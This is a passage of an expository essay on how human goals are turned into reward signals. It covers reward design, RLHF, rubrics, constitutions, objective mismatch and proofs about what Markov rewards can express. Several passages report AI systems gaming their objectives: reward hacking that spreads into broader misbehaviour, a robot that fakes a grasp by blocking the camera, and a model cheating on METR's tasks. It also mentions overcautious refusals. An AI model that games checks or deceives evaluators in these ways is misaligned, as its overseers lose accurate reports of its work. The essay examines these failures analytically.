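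Training on human feedback made the model behave well in ordinary conversation but not in longer autonomous tasks. Telling the model in its training instructions that hacking was acceptable worked better. It still hacked, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. The researchers' explanation fits the fact that models are pretrained on human writing. People who cheat in that writing often do other bad things too, so a model that learns to cheat may become more likely to behave like them in other ways. When the model has permission to hack, hacking no longer suggests a bad character.

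The experiment shows that reward hacking can spread into other misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and told the model about hacks in advance. The result also makes it harder to treat faulty checkers as a purely technical problem, since a faulty test can affect more than the skill it was meant to teach.

### Pressures on animals and pressures on models

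In *The space of minds*, Karpathy compares the pressures that shape language models with those that shaped animals. Animals must keep their bodies alive in a dangerous world, so natural selection gave them fear, anger and disgust, along with drives for status and reproduction. They also live among their own kind and use much of their brainpower to work out what others intend. Language models instead had to imitate human text and earn rewards for completing tasks. Companies also test which version of a model brings users back more often and choose that one, which favours flattery.

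He uses this to explain why models can be very good at one task and very bad at a similar one. An animal has to find food, avoid predators and raise young, and failing at any of these can leave it with no surviving descendants. A model that can't count the letters in "strawberry" stays in use as long as it is good at other things people pay for.

Karpathy exaggerates when he writes that for animals "failing at any task means death." Warblers fail completely at recognising cuckoos, yet they remain common. Like models, animals have uneven abilities, as the nutcracker's memory for buried seeds shows. But animals' weaknesses lie mostly where failure was rare or did little harm to their ancestors, whereas a model's lie where its training text was sparse or where nobody wrote a test. The comparison therefore helps predict where each will fail.

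He also writes of models having an "innate urge" to collect task rewards, but this comparison with animals can mislead. An animal's hunger lasts until it eats, whereas most models receive no loss or reward after training. They keep the habits that earned rewards, including guessing what a checker will accept, even though they get no signal when a guess succeeds, much as a warbler keeps feeding a cuckoo chick that isn't its own.

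### What an objective doesn't settle

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argues against the claim that a language model can't reason or understand because it only predicts the next word. He thinks this claim confuses the process that shaped a system with what goes on inside it. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum thinks about carrying the one, not about surviving or reproducing.

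Alexander admits that evolution is a better parallel to the companies that design models. Next-token prediction is more like the way a brain learns. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. A child might learn to add partly because she needs addition to predict what her teacher will say after "three plus three is". If this theory is right, people are predictors in the same sense as language models, and they can still do arithmetic.

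Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, a plain case of next-token prediction. To predict well, the model had to measure its position in the line rather than rely on a list of words that tend to come before a break. It represented that position as points on a spiral curve in six dimensions and compared it with the length of the line by rotating the curve.

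This refutes the argument that a system trained to predict can only repeat common phrases. GPT-5.4 is further evidence against it, because a model that writes one program to produce another in a language it has hardly seen is not choosing familiar text. But the essay relies on predictive coding more than the evidence supports, since neuroscientists still disagree about how much of the brain's learning the theory explains. People and models also predict different things, so a shared method of learning wouldn't make them alike. Alexander accepts that these differences will give them different strengths and weaknesses.

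McCoy and colleagues argue that training on prediction leaves traces in a model, not that it limits what the model can do. Similarly, ancestors that walked on four legs left people with spines that ache when they stand upright. People also show the same kind of trace as GPT-4, since they remember a sensible sentence much better than the same words in random order.

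## Turning human judgement into a training signal

Silver and colleagues imagined a kitchen robot that already had a reward for cleanliness. A real owner would say "tidy the kitchen", and someone would have to turn that request into a number that training can raise. Engineers can write a formula for the number, fit one to people's choices, or have a model judge the robot's work by written criteria or general principles, but each method loses part of what the owner meant.

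### From "tidy the kitchen" to a score

Suppose the owner leaves behind a counter covered with plates, toys, a bowl of rising dough, an unpaid bill and a cup of tea that her husband is still drinking. She doesn't say that the dough, the bill and the tea should stay where they are, or that the baby is asleep next door.

The engineers then have to decide what to measure. A camera can count the objects on the counter, but it can't smell sour milk or tell whether somebody has paid a bill. In *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that better training can't fully make up for information lost at this stage.

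Next, the engineers weight the measurements. Suppose they subtract 2 points for each object left on the counter, 1 for each minute and 20 for each breakage:

| What the robot does | Objects left | Minutes | Breakages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts things where they belong and leaves the dough, tea and bill | 3 | 30 | 0 | −36 |
| Sweeps everything into a drawer | 0 | 5 | 1 | −25 |
| Sweeps everything into a drawer, carefully | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

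Raising the penalty for breakages to 40 would put the first robot ahead of the second. But no choice of penalties can put the first robot ahead of the third, which leaves fewer objects, takes less time and breaks nothing. The score has no term for whether the family can find their things afterwards.

Finally, the learner receives only the total. A score of −25 could mean a quick job with one broken glass, or 12 objects left after a minute's work. The robot learns only from the kitchens it trains in, and if none of them is next to a sleeping baby, nothing trains it to be quiet. Xiao and colleagues list three ways a formal objective can depart from what people want, and all three occur here. The engineers left out a constraint (the dough), used a poor proxy (the number of objects) and lost the context (the baby).

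### Why requests leave so much out

The owner could have mentioned the dough, but listing everything like it would take her longer than tidying the kitchen herself. She relies on the listener to know what people usually do with dough.

The owner also knows things she can't put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. Similarly, the owner may see at a glance that the kitchen isn't right but struggle to say why. She therefore can't give a complete list of requirements, but showing her kitchens and asking which she prefers might reveal what she wants.

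The person giving the judgement also hasn't decided some things yet. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) describes ill-structured problems by contrast with well-structured ones. A well-structured problem has a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver can represent every situation that might come up and accurately predict what each action will do. All of this must take only a practicable amount of computation.

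Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem is designing a house. The client gives the architect a budget and perhaps a number of rooms, which leaves most of the goal undefined. The architect works out the requirements for the heating only when he gets to that part of the design. Each part is fairly well structured while he works on it, but the whole is not, and a later decision can undo an earlier one without his noticing. Even chess fits this description to some extent. A best move exists in principle, but players can't calculate it, so they use approximate judgements and revise them as the game goes on.

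Simon concluded that problems are rarely well structured until somebody prepares them for a solver. He thought existing methods could handle ill-structured problems, because a program could alternate between solving a small, clear problem and retrieving new considerations from memory. That is plausible for an architect, who has years of training and can consult the client, but a robot trained on a fixed score has nobody to ask. Its owner may also have to fetch spices from a cupboard for a week before she realizes she wants them on the counter, so interviewing her beforehand would not have revealed this preference.

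Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish an incompletely formalised problem from an uncertain one. A robot that is unsure whether the milk is sour can assign a 30% probability to it and weigh the costs of pouring the milk away. But a robot that was never told noise matters has no probability it could adjust to account for noise. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people want explanations from a model because, if its objective leaves something out, a high score can't show that the model is safe or fair, and people need to examine its reasons.

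### Writing the reward by hand

In the oldest method, an engineer writes a formula that calculates a reward at each step from the situation and the action. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined such formulas in 19 publications on self-driving cars. For nine of the publications, they could calculate the total reward for a car that stays parked and for one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In seven of the nine, the car that crashes gets a higher total than the one that stays parked.

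They also calculated how much risk each formula tolerates. If $G$ is the total reward for a trip, driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrives}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crashes})$$

where $p$ is the probability of arriving safely. Suppose staying parked scores 0, arriving scores 10 and crashing scores −90. Then $p$ is 0.9, so training would favour driving as soon as the car arrives on more than nine trips out of ten. None of the nine formulas required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The strictest would favour driving even if the car crashed about 2,000 times as often as that. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the formulas was for a racing game, but the gap is too large for either to matter much.

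One practical argument for a low crash penalty is that a car that is just starting to learn crashes constantly, and if the penalty is too high, it will learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can start with a better policy, or raise the penalty to its proper level as the car improves.

In at least 13 of the 19 publications, the formula also rewarded particular ways of driving, for example by penalising lane changes. Such a penalty would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the formula by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

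Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to write a reward for a version of Singh's hungry and thirsty animal. When food and water were in opposite corners, 53% of the final rewards favoured the wrong behaviour.

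One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, even though the numbers look reasonable as a ranking of how pleasant each state is. The animal tries to increase its total reward, and it can collect 0.3 at every step by standing at the water and drinking. If it leaves for distant food, it may get thirsty on the way and lose a point per step. Most participants (83%) chose numbers by asking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up.

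Trial and error also fits a reward to one particular learner. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had abandoned a reward that did much better with at least one standard learning method. One of them abandoned a reward that led to a score of about 138,000 with such a method and submitted one that led to about 1,000. In a separate test, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well the animal did with each. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking. This fits Sorg and colleagues' finding that the best reward depends on the learner's limits. A reward tuned in this way is therefore a poor record of what its designer wanted, because it partly makes up for the weaknesses of a learner that may later be replaced.

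### Deriving a reward from stated objectives

In August 2026, Shi and Knox's *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* proposed a more orderly procedure that people without training in reinforcement learning could follow. The designer lists the objectives of a task and keeps asking why each one matters until there is no more basic objective to find. "Avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", and "clear the counter" might become "leave room to cook". The designer then finds a way to measure each basic objective.

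The next step removes redundant terms. If counter space and clean pans are enough for dinner to start on time, a reward that includes both needs no separate term for punctuality. A reward covers a quantity if it includes the quantity itself or covers all of its direct causes. Given a diagram of causes and the resources needed to measure each quantity, an algorithm finds the set of terms that covers the required quantities using the fewest resources.

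The last step fits the weights by asking someone to compare imaginary outcomes. Suppose the reward is

$$R = w_1 \times \text{objects put away} \;-\; w_2 \times \text{breakages}$$

The owner prefers 10 objects put away and nothing broken to 20 put away and one broken glass, so $10w_1 > 20w_1 - w_2$, and a breakage counts for more than 10 objects. She also prefers 60 objects and one broken glass to 10 objects and nothing broken, so a breakage counts for less than 50. The next question would test a value near 30. With more terms, the range of possible values becomes a region with many dimensions, and each answer cuts off part of it. The number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of terms.

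The result is a set of admissible weights rather than a single reward. The set shows the uncertainty about the right weight, which an engineer's guess at a single number would not, but robots trained with weights from opposite ends of the set may behave differently. Hurrying will often be worthwhile if a breakage counts for 11 objects, but rarely if it counts for 49.

Shi and Knox see it as an advantage that the answers can never conflict. Each question divides the weights that are still possible, and either answer leaves some of them. For the same reason, the procedure can't detect a mistake. If the owner misreads the first question, the procedure discards the correct weights and no later answer can restore them. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences, similarly warns that stated preferences may not reflect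 what the person believes.

Shi and Knox report no experiments. They assume that a weighted sum is good enough and that somebody knows the causes. Finding good measurements also remains difficult. For example, they suggest using peak acceleration to measure how well a car minimises collisions, but a car that brakes hard to avoid a child has a high peak acceleration and no collision. In driving, the right balance also depends on the region, the weather and the type of road, as *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, so one set of weights may not be enough.

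### Fitting a reward model to choices

Tacit knowledge is a problem for anyone who has to name the terms of a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training for chatbots, nobody has to name them. People see two responses to the same request and choose the better one. Engineers then train a network, the reward model, to take a request and a response and produce a number that accounts for these choices. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rank things from paired comparisons:

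$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores the reward model gives to the two responses. Suppose it gives one tidied kitchen 1.5 and another 0.5. The difference is 1, so it predicts a 73% chance that a person will choose the first. The loss is 0.31 if she does and 1.31 if she chooses the second. After training on many thousands of choices, the reward model provides the reward for the robot or chatbot.

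The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to both would leave it unchanged, so a reward model trained this way learns which of two kitchens is better, but not whether either is good enough.

It also combines the tastes of many people. If 60% of raters prefer the spices on the counter and 40% prefer them in the cupboard, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is only 0.4, but a robot that maximises the score will leave the spices out in every home. Raters often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the people who rated responses for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

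Raters can judge only what they see. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. A photograph of the owner's clear counter would have the same weakness, because it wouldn't show the drawer.

### Scoring with a rubric

Another method is to write a list of criteria for each task, called a rubric, and have a language model check the response against it. The model takes the request, the response and the rubric, and usually outputs the share of the available points that the response earned. A rubric for the kitchen might give 5 points for leaving the dough alone, 3 for a clear counter and 2 for putting the toys in their box. The robot that swept everything into a drawer would get 3 points out of 10. It scored much higher under the earlier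 formula, and it scores badly here only because the author of the rubric thought to include the dough.

Rubrics suit medical advice because good advice has no single correct wording. For HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors helped write more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics for training. On HealthBench, their best method scored up to about 30% higher than training in which a model gives each answer a single overall mark. However, HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which gives a model trained on them an advantage that might not reflect advice a patient would find better.

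More recent evidence comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Edinburgh and elsewhere. It compares systems in which a language model writes a reward, a simulated robot trains on it, and the language model revises the reward based on the results. One of the systems, ERA-U, has no access to the benchmark's own score. It splits the task into parts, and a model that can interpret images judges how well the robot has done. Across 21 tasks, ERA-U ranked above all but one of the earlier methods that had access to the score.

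However, the judge needs enough information. Two of the researchers watched videos of the robots and rated whether the task was complete. For simple jobs such as pressing a button, their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots. Success in those tasks often depends on things that are hard to see, such as how hard a robot presses on an arm. The model had also scored some videos in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and only human inspection exposed the problem.

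### Applying written principles

Unlike a rubric, which is written for one task, a constitution is a list of principles for all tasks. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced training with a constitution in *Constitutional AI*. First, a language model answers a request, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it. Engineers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human choices about harmfulness in training a reward model, so the method still learns from pairwise choices.

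Changing a principle takes much less work than collecting thousands of new human choices, and anyone can read the principles and object to them. But a principle such as "be considerate" leaves the judge to decide what that means in a particular kitchen. Principles can also conflict, for instance when doing a thorough job would wake the baby. Bai and colleagues found that models trained for too long became harsh, or added stock reassurances to most answers to harmful requests. These reassurances fit the wording of a principle but don't help anyone.

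Adding detail is only a partial solution. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues trained large models with essentially one principle, to do what is best for humanity. This prevented many harmful behaviours, but longer lists of principles gave better control over specific harms. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies more on explaining the reasons for its guidance than on rules. Reasons should help a model in situations nobody foresaw, if it applies them the way the people who wrote them would.

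### Objective mismatch

Even a reward model that predicts people's choices well can be a poor guide for training, a problem that Lambert and Calandra (2023) call "objective mismatch" in *The Alignment Ceiling*. Preference training has three parts, each with its own measure of success. The reward model should predict choices, the chatbot should get high scores from the reward model, and the finished chatbot should do well in tests or with users. Engineers tend to assume that progress on one measure brings progress on the others.

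Suppose raters compare pairs of kitchens that people have tidied, and the one with shinier surfaces wins 90% of the time, because people who polish the taps usually put things away too. A reward model that responds only to shine would predict 90% of the choices correctly. A robot trained on it would learn to polish everything and leave the plates in the sink. The reward model would be accurate for the kitchens in its data, but training would produce kitchens unlike any of those.

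Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models on its choices. As they optimised a chatbot against one of these copies, the copy's score kept rising, while the original's score rose at first and then fell. The experiment shows how a copy can fail, but because the original was itself a model, it did not measure the gap between the original and real people.

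Engineers limit the damage by penalising a chatbot for moving too far from its starting point, by stopping training early, and by collecting new choices from raters about its latest responses. Lambert and Calandra suggest that some familiar faults, such as refusing harmless requests or answering everything in the same style, come from mismatch. They mostly argue for this explanation rather than test it, and raters who liked cautious or wordy answers would produce the same faults without any mismatch. In that case, better optimisation would make the chatbot more cautious and wordy, and the fix would have to start with the raters or their instructions.

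### Do language models already understand the request?

If a language model controlled the robot, the owner could say "tidy the kitchen" and reasonably expect it to leave the dough alone, because the model was trained on a lot of text about kitchens. Some people think the problem of specifying goals has largely gone away because models can now interpret informal requests like this.

A model can fill in most of what the owner left out because it was obvious, and even some of her tacit knowledge, since many people have described tidy and untidy rooms. Models can also turn informal requests into formal rewards. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, rewards written by language models are typically far better than those written by people.

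Automatically generated rewards still fail fairly often. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined rewards from two automatic systems, Eureka and URDP, for 20 tasks with simulated robot hands. With Eureka, 21.2% of the rewards gave the robot nothing useful to learn from, and another 10.4% let it score highly while failing the task. For URDP, the figures were 12.6% and 4.7%. The paper promotes a rival method, so its authors had a reason to look for faults.

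The Bird's-Eye study found that a robot can score well on a benchmark and still behave badly. In tasks where humanoid robots had to walk and crawl, nine of the 67 trained policies reached at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and the videos show robots flailing frantically. Another robot, trained to scratch a patient's itch, also scored well but at one point pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

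A language model has surely learned that people don't flail when they walk and that scratching an arm shouldn't crush it. The researchers note that task descriptions usually say what to achieve and leave out most of how to achieve it. What the model had learned about how people walk didn't shape the robot's movement, perhaps because nobody asked for a natural walk or because one is hard to express in code. The benchmark's hand-written reward was also at fault, since a robot programmed to hop backwards scored about as well. Adding a rating for naturalness would help, though people agree less about naturalness than about whether a task is complete. The two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.54 for naturalness and 0.83 for completion. Both raters were also authors, so a larger group might disagree more.

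A model that understood the words perfectly still wouldn't know that the bill is unpaid. LaCroix compares giving a task to a machine with hiring a mechanic or electing a politician, because in each case one side acts for the other and each knows things the other doesn't. He argues that only language can carry enough information to align their goals reliably in complicated situations. Today's models use language far better than those of 2022, when he was writing. But language helps only with what somebody says, so the robot has to ask about the bill, and the owner has to put up with the question. Asking won't settle where the spices should go if she hasn't decided yet.

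Understanding a request also doesn't ensure that training will reward acting on it. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tasks, though it probably understood what the people who set them wanted. If a checker, a rater or another model gives the robot full marks for using the drawer, training will favour doing so, however well the robot understands kitchens. The owner will find out when she looks for the bill, but this will affect the robot's training only if somebody has arranged to collect her complaint.

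## What a reward function can and cannot express

The kitchen robot's engineers tried several rewards, and each one left out part of what the owner wanted. They may have missed a reward that captures everything the owner wanted, or no such reward may exist.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis rules out the second possibility. The hypothesis, as quoted in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. *Reward is enough* makes a different claim, about where abilities come from.

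In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the hypothesis by imagining that Alice has a task in mind and Bob learns to maximise whatever reward she gives him. In the simplest version, her task is a list of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy has a higher expected total reward than every unacceptable one. Abel and colleagues proved that for some tasks no such reward exists.

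They also proved that finding a reward is easy once Alice has written her list and knows exactly how Bob's world works. Each policy's total reward is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so her requirements are a set of linear inequalities. Linear programming, a standard method, either solves them or shows that they have no solution. But the list can be enormous. With 100 states and two actions there are about $10^{30}$ policies, and the kitchen owner couldn't sort even a small fraction of them into acceptable and unacceptable.

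### Keeping to one side of the corridor

Suppose a hospital robot switches between two corridors at every step, whatever it does. In each corridor it can keep left or keep right. The hospital doesn't mind which side the robot uses, as long as it uses the same side in both corridors, so that people know what to expect. The policies left-left and right-right are therefore acceptable, while left-right and right-left are not.

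Let $r_1(a)$ be the reward for action $a$ in the first corridor and $r_2(b)$ the reward for action $b$ in the second. A policy that always does $a$ in the first and $b$ in the second has the value

$$V(a,b) = c_1\,r_1(a) + c_2\,r_2(b)$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the numbers of visits to each corridor, with later visits discounted. If the robot starts in the first corridor, $c_1 = 1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\dots$ and $c_2 = \gamma+\gamma^3+\gamma^5+\dots$. These numbers are the same for all four policies, because the robot's actions don't affect where it goes. Writing $L$ for left and $R$ for right, the two acceptable policies have a combined value of

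$$V(L,L)+V(R,R) = c_1\big[r_1(L)+r_1(R)\big] + c_2\big[r_2(L)+r_2(R)\big]$$

The values of the two unacceptable policies, $V(L,R)+V(R,L)$, add up to the same total, since each of the four rewards again appears once. No choice of the four rewards can therefore rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones, because the acceptable pair would then need a larger total.

Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of this case, in which the agent must take a different action in each state. Swapping "left" and "right" in one corridor turns one case into the other. They add that changing the transitions or the discount factor would not help. In this kind of problem, a learner can always get from a worse policy to the best one by changing its action in one state at a time, without losing value at any step. If left-left is best, a learner that starts at right-right must pass through a mixed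 policy to reach it, so that mixed policy must score at least as well as right-right.

The engineers could still get an acceptable robot by giving it 1 point for keeping left in either corridor. But this reward ranks right-right below both policies the hospital wants to avoid. The engineers would have to choose a side in advance and change the reward if people in the building turned out to keep right.

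Abel and colleagues tested how common such cases are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small random environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies in a set differed more from one another. Because the sets were random, these results don't show how often the problem affects goals that people actually have.

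### Remembering the last action

The obstacle disappears if the reward can depend on the previous action. The robot could receive 1 whenever it keeps to the same side as in the previous step, and 0 otherwise. Both consistent policies then earn $\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 9 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, and both mixed policies earn 0. The proof no longer applies because a policy's value is not a sum of one term for each corridor.

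The proof covers only Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state) but not on anything earlier. Engineers can make the new reward Markov by adding the previous action to the state, so that "in the second corridor" becomes "in the second corridor, having just kept left". Whether a Markov reward can express a goal therefore depends on what the state includes.

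A richer state also has a drawback. If the state contained everything that had ever happened, no state would occur twice, so the robot could never return to a state and use what it had learned there.

A chatbot's state includes all the text so far. An editor may accept either British or American spelling as long as a document uses only one, a preference with the same structure as the corridor goal. A reward model that scores a complete response can easily express this preference. The theorem is a more serious problem for robots whose state includes only their current position and surroundings.

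### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues asked which goals a Markov reward can express. They define a history as a sequence of observations and actions, and represent a goal as a set of preferences between histories and between gambles that lead to different histories with given probabilities. A Markov reward with a suitable discount can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. For each axiom, the table gives a human goal that plausibly breaks it.

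| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that may break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good | Being both just and merciful |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Enjoying biscuits while keeping to a diet |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of C to both A and B doesn't change which is better | Treating two children fairly |
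| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | Never risking a life for money |
| Temporal indifference | Starting with the same event multiplies the strength of every preference about what follows by one factor, which can't be negative | Keeping promises |

Bowling and colleagues mention that some philosophers consider the virtues of justice and mercy impossible to compare. A judge may be unable to say whether a deserved prison sentence is better than a pardon. This differs from indifference, because if she found them equally good, taking one day off the sentence would settle the matter.

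A dieter may prefer one biscuit to none, two to one, and so on up to twenty, because a single biscuit never makes a noticeable difference, yet still prefer none to twenty. Bowling and colleagues reply to examples of human irrationality that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This reply works well for the dieter, who would probably agree that he made a mistake, but less well for the judge, who may have thought the matter through and still have no ranking.

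The third goal comes up when a mother has one sweet and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them. The independence axiom requires her to value the coin toss no more than giving the sweet to either child. She could satisfy the axiom by treating "got the sweet after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "got the sweet". Like adding the last action to the robot's state, this works by describing the world in more detail.

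People often say they would not accept any risk of a child's death, however small, for ten dollars, which would violate continuity. But the same people drive across town with a child in the car to save ten dollars, so many of them may accept the trade when nobody describes it that way.

The fifth axiom is the new one. Let $u$ be the utility of a history, a number that is higher for better histories, and let $t\cdot A$ be the history that begins with event $t$ and continues with $A$. The axiom then becomes

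$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A)-u(B)\big]$$

The factor $\gamma(t)$ is between 0 and 1 and depends only on the event $t$. Someone who normally prefers staying home to going out to dinner, but prefers going once she has promised to, breaks the axiom because the promise reverses her preference. The corridor goal also breaks it. Staying on the same side is better than switching, so either keeping left first or keeping right first must reverse whatever preference the hospital would have without it.

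The axiom also explains where the reward comes from. Moving the terms with $A$ to one side and the terms with $B$ to the other gives

$$u(t\cdot A) - \gamma(t)\,u(A) = u(t\cdot B) - \gamma(t)\,u(B)$$

This holds for any two continuations, so the quantity on each side can't depend on the continuation at all. It depends only on $t$, and it is the reward, $r(t)$. The utility of any history $h$ that follows $t$ then satisfies

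$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

This is the usual sum of discounted rewards, except that the discount can vary from one event to the next.

Preferences that satisfy only the first four axioms still allow a kind of reward, in which the agent receives, after each event, the resulting change in the utility of its history so far. These changes add up to the utility of the whole history. But this reward may depend on the entire history, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Someone would also need to know $u$ already, and nobody knows it for most human goals.

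### Fairness, risk and keeping options open

The axioms are hard to check for a practical task. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead examined three kinds of task that engineers might want to set, and proved that a Markov reward with a fixed discount can express almost none of them.

Some tasks combine several objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can replace several only if it is a weighted sum of them. Suppose an ambulance service wants to maximise the score of whichever of its two districts does worse. One plan scores 8 in the first district and 0 in the second, another does the reverse, and a third scores 3 in both. The service prefers the third plan. But if each district has a weight of 1, the lopsided plans each total 8 and the even plan totals only 6. Moving weight from one district to the other raises the total of the plan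 that favours the district with more weight.

Other tasks involve caution about risk. Most people would prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists represent this caution by applying a curve to the total reward, so that each additional unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can represent it for all possible histories, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more, as it nearly always is in practice.

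Applying a concave function to each reward separately doesn't have the same effect. If engineers replace every reward with its square root, sixteen rewards of 1 still add up to 16 (ignoring discounting), while a single reward of 16 shrinks to 4. The learner would then prefer instalments to a lump sum, which isn't the same as preferring safety. A cautious agent has to know how much it has already collected, because someone who has this month's rent can afford a gamble that would be reckless for someone who doesn't.

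The remaining tasks, which Skalse and Abate call modal, concern what an agent could do rather than what it does. Their example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting point, which a robot can obey without ever going back. No ordinary reward expresses this instruction in every environment. In a building they know, engineers could list the rooms with doors that lock behind the robot and penalise it for entering them, but the list would be wrong for the next building.

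All three results depend on Skalse and Abate's strict definition, which requires the reward to put every policy in the right order, including the bad ones. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy the best, a Markov reward could always do it, provided that the policy takes a fixed action in each state. They defend the stricter definition by pointing out that training on a complicated task rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the imperfect ones matters. This is a good reason to care about more than the best policy, but engineers may not need the whole ranking to be right, because misordering two policies that training would never produce has no practical effect.

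### Richer languages for goals

Engineers don't have to state every goal as a Markov reward. Skalse and Abate point to existing methods for learning some tasks of all three kinds, so their theorems limit what Markov rewards can express without limiting what a machine can learn to do.

One alternative is a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks progress through a task and gives rewards based on that progress. For the hospital robot, it would need only three settings: not started, last kept left, and last kept right. This gives the robot the memory it needs without recording its entire past.

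Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, lets people describe a task without choosing numbers. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) uses a version with four basic constructions. An agent can achieve a condition, achieve it while keeping another condition true throughout, complete one task and then another, or complete either of two tasks. The hospital could ask the robot to reach the exit either by keeping left throughout or by keeping right throughout. A program then turns the description into rewards.

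A correct description of a task can still be hard to learn from. In one example from the work on AutoSpec, a system that revises such descriptions, an agent has to cross a building of nine rooms by way of a middle region, part of which is a trap it can't escape. The description allows the agent to enter the trap, so the agent may complete the first half of the task in a way that makes the second half impossible. AutoSpec examines the agent's attempts and redefines the region to exclude the trap. It can also add a stopping point along the way or look for another route.

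Ambadkar and colleagues prove that anything that satisfies the revised description also satisfies the original. This protects the user from a system that makes the task easier by changing it. It doesn't help if the original description was incomplete, because a robot could satisfy both versions and still wake the baby.

The usual form of temporal logic also describes only what happens, so it can't express the instruction to remain able to return. Skalse and Abate note that a branching version, which covers the different ways events might go, can express many statements about what is possible.

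One way to make a learner cautious about risk is to have it predict the whole distribution of its total reward instead of just the average. It would then know that the gamble pays either 11 or nothing. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that this alone doesn't let the learner pursue new goals. If it still chooses by the average, it will take the gamble. It needs a different rule for choosing, and they cite recent work on learners that track the reward collected so far and can aim, for example, to keep the total within a set range.

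### The form of a goal and its meaning

Abel and Ho offer a way to interpret results like these, using the distinction in linguistics between form and meaning. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but have the same meaning. Similarly, rewards are the form of a goal, and the goal's meaning is how it ranks policies, so a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself.

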